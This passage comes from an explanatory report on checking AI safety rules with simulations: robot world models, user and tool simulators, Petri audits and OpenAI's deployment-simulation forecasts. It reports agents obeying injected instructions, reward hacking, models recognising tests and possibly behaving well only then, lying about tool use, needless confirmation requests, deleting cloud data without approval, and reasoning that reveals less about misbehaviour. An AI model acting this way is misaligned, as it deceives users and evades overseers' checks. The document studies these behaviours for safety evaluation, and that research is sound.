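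A general video-quality score on recorded actions went from 72.84 to 72.51 over the same training. A developer who looked only at that score would have seen no improvement, and before the training would not have known that almost half of the altered movements produced impossible results. Plausible video can still be wrong, for example if it shows an object slipping from the gripper when the real gripper would have held it. DreamTrue missed 11 real successes, almost as many as Ctrl-World.

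Successes that occur only in simulation do more damage when a developer trains a policy inside the world model. Yin and colleagues trained policies in two world models. Training in PlayWorld raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. In the other, built from human demonstrations, the policy began to exploit the model's inability to predict some failures, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

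The judge can add to the overrating. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) tested their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 videos of real robots, so any mistake had to be the judge's. It recognised all 24 successes but counted 6 of the 24 failures as successes. At that rate, even with a perfect world model, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score 32.5%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 85%. This scoring error has the same pattern as the error in the dynamics, so comparing final scores can't separate the two.

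### Cheaper frames and a lost ranking

Many video models generate a frame by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Using fewer steps reduces computation, and Scardecchia and Yang tested how it affects judgments of policies. They ran three robot policies on 17 tasks inside five world models, with ten starting images per task and three runs from each image. They then compared the simulated success rates with published results from real robots.

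| World model | Correlation with 10 steps | Correlation with 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Trained to make the next frame's internal code predictable | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Trained to infer the robot's action from two frames | 0.57 | 0.51 |

These correlations are lower than RoboWorld's partly because they compare individual tasks, where chance has more influence, instead of averages over many tasks.

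With two steps, the standard model no longer ranked the three policies in their real order. The policies and training data had not changed, so the rank reversal came from the reduced computation. A developer might cut the number of steps to allow more runs, which would reduce the sampling error but increase the misspecification.

The last two models in the table kept the correct order with two noise-removing steps. World models of this type predict a compressed code for each frame, which a second network turns into a picture. Developers usually train the code only to reproduce the picture. Scardecchia and Yang also trained it to change in predictable ways from one frame to the next, which leaves less work for the noise-removing steps. They also gave the second network an earlier frame to use, but that change alone did not help (the correlation with two steps was 0.15). They trained each of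 these world models only once and used only three policies, so the differences between the two successful methods may be due to chance.

### Approving or blocking single actions

A world model can also serve as a guard that predicts the result of each proposed action and blocks the action if the predicted result is bad. Winfield's robot worked in a similar way. The accuracy of a model's overall success rate is a poor guide to how well such a guard would work, because opposite errors cancel in an average. Of 240 runs, DreamTrue predicted success in 12 that failed and failure in 11 that succeeded. Its overall success rate was only 0.4 percentage points too high, but a guard with the same errors would have made 23 wrong decisions.

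In the ask-or-act example, suppose for illustration that the computer assistant's guard made mistakes at Ctrl-World's rates. It would predict a good outcome for 18% of destructive tasks and a bad outcome for 13.5% of harmless ones. In 1,000 tasks, 20 of them destructive, it would block about 16 destructive tasks and allow the other 4. It would also block about 130 harmless tasks, so almost nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes.

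If each accident counts as a loss of 100, the average loss from accidents would then be 0.36 per task instead of 2.0. The guard would be better than no guard only if each wrongly blocked task counted as a loss of less than about 12. At DreamTrue's error rates, the guard would let fewer than 2 destructive steps through but still block about 112 harmless tasks, and the limit on the loss per blocked task would rise to about 16. Halving the imagined successes makes the guard much safer but only slightly less obstructive, because harmless tasks are much more common.

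Tu and colleagues tested a milder use of the world model, which was to help choose between actions instead of blocking them. They used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks in a conventional robot simulator. At each decision, the policy proposed four short sequences of movements, HF-WM generated a video of each, and a separate model picked the most promising. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%, and the average run became about 1% shorter.

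This gain is small for a world model whose success rates correlated at 0.983 with real ones. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Tu and colleagues had retrained the model for the new tasks. Choosing the best-looking of four predictions is subject to the optimizer's curse. The four proposals also came from the same policy and may often have been too similar for the choice to matter.

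A developer can partly correct a guard in use, because each action it approves has a real result to compare with its prediction. If the guard predicted that a command would delete only temporary files and the command also deleted a user's folder, the developer can make it more cautious about similar commands. This correction is slow when the harm is rare. The guard in the example would let through an average of 3.6 accidents per 1,000 tasks, but the number in any given 1,000 could easily range from 0 to 8. The developer would need several thousand tasks, with real accidents among them, to tell whether an adjustment had helped.

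Wrong blocks are even harder to correct. Nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmless, so the log would contain no evidence of the 133 mistakes. A guard trained only on approved actions can become stricter after each accident, with no data to show when it is too strict. The developer can avoid this by running a random sample of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the user's files, or by asking a person to review them.

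### From robot policies to general rules

The robot results apply best to other domains when the cause of an error is not specific to robots. Any world model that learns mostly from successful runs has little data on failures, whether it predicts video or the output of a computer command. The difference between correlation and calibration also applies outside robotics.

The levels of agreement found in the robot tests carry over less well to a rule like "ask first". The simulation in those tests had to predict how objects move, and a dropped cup falls the same way whichever policy controls the robot. The value of "ask first" depends on people, whose attention may change once they get used to the rule.

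Robot tasks are also short, and a judge can usually see at the end whether the carrot is in the bowl. Many rules for AI systems exist to prevent harm that is rare or appears later. An assistant that destroys data in 2% of its tasks has about a one in six chance of completing 90 trials without destroying any. A check the size of HF-WM's could therefore miss the harm, even if the simulation matched the trials closely.

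A developer could make the same comparison for rules by running several of them both in simulation and with real users. Each rule would add only one point to the comparison and would require a group of users who had followed it long enough to get used to it. Testing eight rules would take far longer than testing eight robot policies, and the interval around the correlation would be just as wide.

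## Language models that play users and tools

Recruiting real users to test every version of a rule is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model, called a user simulator, play the user instead. In some tests, another language model simulates the tools, writing the replies a database or email program would send. Together, the two models form a world model of everything the agent interacts with.

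### How a simulated conversation becomes a score

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, the user simulator receives private instructions. One customer, for example, wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but only the thermostat if the shop has no such keyboard. The agent can't see these instructions. It has the shop's policies and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders, and it has to learn what the customer wants from the conversation. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database matches the one that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

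The tools in τ-bench are ordinary code, so a refund changes the database as a real refund would. In an emulated tool, a language model replaces the code. It reads a description of the tool and the agent's request, then writes a plausible reply. This lets a developer test an agent with tools that would be slow to build or dangerous to use.

The score therefore depends on the user, the tools and the checking program as well as the agent. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) accordingly treats the user simulator as part of the measuring apparatus. Chen also found that a scoring program had read the τ-bench database after the benchmark had overwritten it with the correct answer, so many failures counted as successes. Over 4,320 runs, correcting this error lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first. Adding graders would not make up for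 an unrealistic simulated user, because graders can agree perfectly about a distorted conversation, as Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*.

Researchers can measure a user simulator's error by replacing it with people and keeping the agent, tasks and scoring the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this for all 165 τ-bench tasks.

### Simulated customers and human ones

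In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the same design on 18 retail tasks. To choose them, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then replaced the simulated user and attempted four tasks each with the same agent.

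The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with US participants, which is close to 50% only because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues summarise these gaps as a calibration error, the average absolute difference between the simulated and human success rates across the six levels.

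| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Part of the calibration error probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. With only five runs, a task with a true simulated success rate of 20% has a one in three chance of failing every time. Tasks picked because they failed all five runs would therefore do better on average if the same simulated user tried them again, an effect known as regression to the mean. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task that failed all five runs has an expected success rate of 14%. Sorting could then account for almost half of the 30.8-point gap in the hardest group.

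It accounts for much less of the gap in the group with three successes out of five, where the expected rate is 57%, still 18 points above the human result. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is therefore harder to dismiss than the underestimate on the hardest ones, although each group contains only three tasks.

On the same assumption, even a simulated user who behaved exactly like the participants would have a calibration error of at least 8.6 points. The error for speakers of Standard American English, 11.7 points, is not far above that minimum, but the error for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 20.3 points, is well above it. Sorting can't explain the difference between the groups, because both attempted the same tasks and the simulated scores were the same. The difference in their success rates was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education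 and experience with AI. But the first group was White and the second Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between them.

Seshadri and colleagues also told the simulated user to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if the true rates were evenly spread, about 11 of 18 tasks would be expected to move even if the prompt stayed the same.

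The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user caused 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users, while the agent caused 24% and 49%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's execution and overlook the misunderstandings. However, the human participants were paid to follow a script. Real customers might be less likely to forget what they wanted and more likely to give up.

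### Changing only the simulated user

Seshadri and colleagues also compared four simulated users on all 115 retail tasks, which are easier on average than the 18 in the human study. The same agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with one simulated user and 75.9% with another.

Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a larger spread in *UserProxyBench*. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent for 375 tasks and had seven models play the user in turn. The agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

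| Type of task | Number of tasks | Range with all seven users | Range without GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 0.833–0.965 | 0.833–0.965 |
| Airline | 50 | 0.640–0.920 | 0.800–0.920 |
| Retail | 114 | 0.588–0.886 | 0.719–0.886 |
| Banking | 97 | 0.412–0.458 | 0.412–0.458 |
| Mean of the four | 375 | 0.644–0.796 | 0.720–0.796 |

One simulated user, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for half of the overall spread. Each user had only one run per task, so each mean score has a standard error of up to about 0.02. The mean scores for the other six users span 0.076, and a span of about 0.05 could arise by chance even if those users were identical. The drop to 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini is too large to be chance.

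Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, made a similar comparison on 50 long tasks based on a payments company's procedures. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the success rate ranged from 30.7% to 36.0% across four simulated users, and they concluded that the results were relatively robust to the choice of simulated user.

There are several possible reasons for the narrower spread. These tasks are so hard that the agent fails about two thirds of them whichever model plays the user. The banking tasks in UserProxyBench are also hard, and their scores differ by less than 5 points even with GPT-5.4-mini included. Zhao and colleagues had also tightened the simulated customer's instructions, which leaves less room for models to play the customer differently. In an earlier version, the customer broke the rules of the conversation in 4 of 50 tasks, for example by giving several approvals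 at once. In the revised version it never did. Perhaps, too, none of the four models was weak.

Sampling error also limits the comparison. Each of the four rates comes from 150 runs and has a standard error of up to 3.9 points, so the rates for four identical users could easily span 5 points, and a real difference of similar size could go undetected. Running the same simulated users on both sets of tasks, with the same agent, would help separate these explanations.

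The customer's behaviour can matter despite the narrow spread. When Zhao and colleagues removed the simulated customer and put all the customer's information in the opening message, strict success for another agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rose from 43.3% to 70.0%.

Jain and Sandhu found a much weaker effect when simulated users volunteered information too early. Users broke their instructions this way more often than any other, but the agent's pass rate differed by only about 4 points on average. The kind of information volunteered may explain why the effect was weaker. In one telecom task, the user opened with a name and phone number, which any agent would have requested anyway. By contrast, the payments customers have constraints, such as a limit on total fees, that an agent has to think to ask about and then remember through a long task.

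### Checking the simulated user

A task score is a poor check on the simulated user. In 24.4% of the conversations where Jain and Sandhu's agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one of its instructions. In one, a simulated customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode on a phone but never did, and the task still counted as a success. Their fidelity score, the share of conversations in which the user follows every instruction, would detect some of these cases. But it would not detect a simulated user that follows every instruction and is still more attentive than any real customer.

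Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting faults in simulated users. They replayed real sessions in which people had built things like web apps with an agent, and altered the simulated user in ten ways, such as changing its goal or making it favour one agent. The checks from four earlier studies caught at most six of the ten faults. None caught the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. Some combined scores for simulator quality even rose when the researchers told the simulated user to approve broken work.

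Their own checks caught all ten, but they designed them with these gaps in mind, so the checks may do less well on new faults. They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best reproduced the agents' ranking was not the one that behaved most like real users, so a developer may need one simulator to rank rules and another to predict how people will react to them.

### Emulated tools

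ToolEmu, an early tool emulator published in 2024, used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real risks and the rest to be false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed, because the reviewers could not assess accidents that the emulator never produced.

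*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of emulated tools by comparing them with real code. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the current state of a system, a request to a tool and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the stored data. The table shows how often the predicted data were exactly right.

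| Changes the request really makes | Test cases | Predicted data exactly right, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

Exact matching is a strict standard. One wrong timestamp makes a prediction fail, and some timestamps can't be known without running the code. The models also had their reasoning modes switched off, and newer models may do better. But the models received the correct state each time, which made the test easy in one respect. In a long conversation an emulator usually has to remember what has changed, so its mistakes can build up.

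The direction of the errors matters more for judging rules. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to leave out side effects, and that when a request should have changed many items, several models often predicted no change. If a command to delete a customer's account also deletes their invoices, an emulator that leaves out the second effect makes the command look safer than it is.

The agent may have no way to notice that the predicted data are wrong. In cases with at least three changes where the predicted data were wrong, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. The agent, and a judge who saw only the conversation, would then read a correct message even though the system's data were wrong.

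### Realistic environments and unsafe behaviour

If emulators leave out harm, agents should look less safe in more realistic environments. Li and colleagues report this pattern in their comparison of 40 safety benchmarks. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real software inside isolated containers. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of its tasks with a safety risk, even when the user's request was harmless. ToolEmu's figure was 23.9%.

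This comparison doesn't separate the effect of realism from the effect of difficulty. The two benchmarks have different tasks, agents and scoring, and Li and colleagues compared published results instead of running the same tasks in both environments. The 23.9% figure is also for ToolEmu's safest agent, so it isn't comparable with a range that includes less safe agents.

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks themselves. Two of these test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In the less realistic one, InjecAgent, ten of the twelve models never followed the hidden instructions. In the more realistic one, AgentDojo, the same ten followed them in 50% to 100% of cases. The attacks and tasks differed here too, so this large gap may not be due to realism alone.

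It is also odd that three of the strongest models never fell for the attack in InjecAgent but always fell for it in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues interpret this as a real vulnerability because the results were consistent across most of AgentDojo's settings. But the results would be equally consistent if someone had read the score the wrong way round, counting resisted attacks as successful.

A better test would run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with working tools and once with a language model emulating them. Any difference in unsafe behaviour would come from the emulation.

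### Petri and automated audits

In the tests described so far, people wrote the scenarios in advance. An automated auditing tool also has a language model invent the scenario. Anthropic built one such tool, Petri, because there are far more possible behaviours than researchers can test by hand. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops it with a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an audit starts from a seed, a short instruction describing what to investigate. The software comes with more than 170 seeds. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the background instructions for the model under test, describes some tools, and then plays both the user and the tools. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

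The auditor searches for bad behaviour, so the share of audits that find it is not an estimate of how often it will occur in use. An audit can show that a rule can be broken, but estimating the rule's value also requires knowing how common the situations that lead to a breach are.

Audits also raise the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and the next section covers OpenAI's measurements of how often its models do so. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of test conversations and always follows the rule in those, but follows it at a rate c when it notices nothing. The measured rate is then

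a + (1 − a)c.

If the agent recognises 50% of tests (a) and its true rate of following the rule is 80% (c), it will follow the rule in 90% of tests, which halves the measured violations. If the agent recognises tests of two rules equally often, this error doesn't change their order but can still push a bad rule over a threshold. If it recognises them at different rates, the order can reverse. A rule with a true rate of 80% would score 92% if the agent recognised 60% of its tests, putting it ahead of a rule with a true rate of 90% whose tests the agent never recognised.

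Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of clues that a scenario is a test: those from the environment, such as implausible users or inconsistent tool replies, and those that belong to the task, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information. Developers can usually remove clues from the environment, but a rule about what to do with evidence of fraud can be tested only in a scenario that contains such evidence, even if it makes the scenario look suspicious.

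Attempts to make audits more realistic have had mixed results. In research for Anthropic, the auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and code instead of inventing its own. The audits' average win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, did not change significantly. The model's awareness of being tested may not have been suppressing reward hacking, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise for the added realism to matter.

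More natural user messages helped less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that individual messages became more realistic, but whole transcripts were no harder to tell from real ones because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations still developed unnaturally. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes Dish, a newer addition that runs audits with the model's actual system prompt and surrounding software.

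### Rules that these tests are likely to misjudge

Rules that depend on a person's attention are probably the most affected by these errors. A simulated user has its instructions in view at every turn and answers every message. In BizAgentBench, the simulated customer approves each request on its exact terms and has to approve again if the terms change. This is a sensible test of whether an agent asks for approval, but it gives little evidence of whether a busy customer would read the request. Each simulated conversation also normally starts afresh, so the user can't get tired of being asked. In the ask-or-act example, this kind of error was enough to reverse the verdict.

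Simulated users can also be too lenient, so the error doesn't always favour such rules. A developer can measure it by planting mistakes in the agent's proposals and comparing the number that simulated users catch with the number that real users catch once they are used to the rule.

A rule to ask clarifying questions may have the opposite problem. If the simulated user volunteers everything at the start, the questions take time and gain nothing, so the rule looks worse than it is. In successful conversations, Jain and Sandhu's agent asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call when the user disclosed too much.

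Rules that tell an agent to hold back when in doubt can look too good if the test rewards inaction. Caban cites an audit of benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks. Rules against destructive actions, by contrast, can appear to prevent very little when a language model emulates the tools and leaves out the damage.

Simulation should be more reliable for rules whose effects depend mainly on software that the test actually runs. One BizAgentBench task requires the agent to keep at least $20 in an account at all times. In one run the agent spent the whole balance of $60, and later payments brought it back to $28.66. The program recorded the violation without having to predict how a person would react, because it checked the balance after every change. A check of only the final balance would have passed this run.

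## Forecasts checked after an AI model is released

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer can give it the openings of many real conversations with the old model, count how often its replies are bad, and use that count to forecast the rate after release. The developer can then check the forecast once people are using the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI and called it deployment simulation.

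### How the forecasts work

Suppose model Y is in use and model X may replace it. The researchers pick user messages at random from Y's conversations and keep each conversation up to and including that message. X writes the next reply. A grading model checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast rate for X. After X's release, the same grading model checks X's real replies.

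The data were about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They came only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments. The 20 categories of misbehaviour included hateful content, invented facts and "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

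Four releases allow three forecasts, because each forecast requires the previous model's conversations. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, which the main results use. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The July version of the paper reports the same main results as Williams and colleagues gave in June.

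### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, use real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. They cover nine categories of disallowed content, so there are 27 changes to predict across the three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Real change in the rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
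|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes. The older tests had six misses there, and three of those were ties in the extremism category, where the tests found no violations before or after the change and so gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older tests in 7 of 10.

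Before release, a developer knows only which changes the simulation predicts will be large, not which ones will be. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. This figure is more useful for a release decision than 12 of 13, although it comes from few cases, most of them retrospective.

### Predicting the rate

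Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

Much of this agreement occurs because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies, and assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would also have predicted most of that range. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

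The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

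The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common, which no one could have learned from the old rate. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the real rate tripled. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 for calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 would have passed in the simulation, even though its real rate and its predecessor's were both above the limit.

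The team's main test, chosen in advance, scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, then averaged the scores over the categories. The simulation did not do better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Common misbehaviours have the most influence on this average, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened it most. Without that category, the average would have favoured the simulation, but dropping a category after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of choosing the test in advance. The earlier forecasts were not significantly better than assuming no change either.

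Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. The result for the 11 favours the simulation, because assuming no change was bound to be wrong in those categories. A developer deciding on a release can't yet know which categories will change that much.

The simulation gave a more accurate rate than the older tests in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the team corrected an error in the older tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes. The older tests also don't produce rates directly, so the team had to convert the scores into rates with a line fitted to only three earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the simulation's success with large changes but not its failure to beat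 the assumption of no change.

The direction of the errors matters when a verdict depends on a threshold. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

### Where the errors came from

To find the sources of error, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own conversations, which became available after its release. Call the rate of misbehaviour in this replay S, the original forecast F and the real rate R. Then

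F / R = (F / S) × (S / R).

The first factor, F/S, is the error from the openings, because F and S used the same model in the same simulated environment and differed only in the source of the openings. The second factor, S/R, is the error from the environment. S and R used the same model and the same source of openings, so any difference beyond chance came from how the simulation ran the model and its tools.

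The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment alone made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software used in ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

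In the terms used earlier, an unfaithful environment is a misspecified world model. The error from the openings is a coverage problem, since people may bring different tasks to the new model, and its earlier replies change the course of conversations. The openings caused little error here, perhaps because the models were successive versions of the same product. But if a model had a major new ability, people could start having conversations with it that are rare in the old records.

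Usage also changes while a model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions contributed to the weekly variation. They suggest using the most recent conversations.

Before releasing a new model X, a developer can measure the environment error by having the previous model Y reply to the openings of its own past conversations and comparing the results with Y's real record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving users. OpenAI then forecast the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 by comparing simulations of the two models, so that errors common to both would cancel.

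The GPT-5.4 data suggest that applying the simulated change between models to the earlier model's real rate improves forecasts only sometimes. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both well below the real rates. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But across the nine categories of disallowed content, this correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged.

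### Whether models recognise the simulation

Replaying real conversations should reduce evaluation awareness, since the user's messages are real. To test this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label conversations as real use or as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

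The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit thoughts that someone was testing its alignment. They found such thoughts in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of conversations from a set of tests for scheming. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises trigger these thoughts, which could explain why they were rarer in the simulation.

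In all these simulations, GPT-5.2 replied to openings from its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue from another model's replies, which it might detect as unusual. Later results for coding agents were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks, 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's simulations of the same tasks, and 0.76% of the original records. The comparison with the original records is rough because they came from a mixture of models.

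### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' replies. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent.

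They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result when the agent made the same request
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past requests and replies
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had no help, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four kinds of help, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

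This test measures whether the simulation looks real, not whether its predictions are correct. A judge might miss the hidden data errors that Liu and colleagues found in emulated tools, although running commands in a copy of the code should prevent many such errors. Comparing rates of misbehavior in simulated and real tasks is a stronger check, and GPT-5.4's rates matched to roughly within the margin of error.

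The original conversation also helps less when the new agent takes different steps from the old one. An agent that follows a new rule would often do this, so a realism score from ordinary model updates might overstate how realistic simulations would be when used to judge rules.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has also published forecasts for newer models, but they have been hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the original graders and settings until the check is complete, even if better ones become available.

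The simulation of internal coding work predicted that severe misbehaviour would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines severe misbehaviour as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. This agreement is a useful partial check on the simulation, and it concerns the kind of harm that the rule "ask before deleting anything" is meant to prevent.

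The simulation predicted that GPT-6 Astra would misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 matched tasks, the monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a 53% reduction. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, counting only random variation. The forecast came out with the model, so OpenAI could not yet compare it with public use.

One reason to doubt the improvement is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported concerns that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's tests. Leaving out the tasks where either model's reasoning showed such awareness gave almost the same reduction, 57%. This makes stated awareness a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out awareness that the model didn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had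 become less informative about its misbehaviour, which could lower the number of flags.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's comparison, because the conversations are private. They can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

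Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to separate common from rare misbehaviour, but not precise enough for most thresholds. Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat contains few long tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

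Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For 11 models, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, the automated auditing tool, with a rank correlation of 0.973. They suggest this may be because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects high-stakes behaviour, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Neither ranking was checked against real use, so the agreement doesn't show that either is right.

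### New and rare misbehaviour

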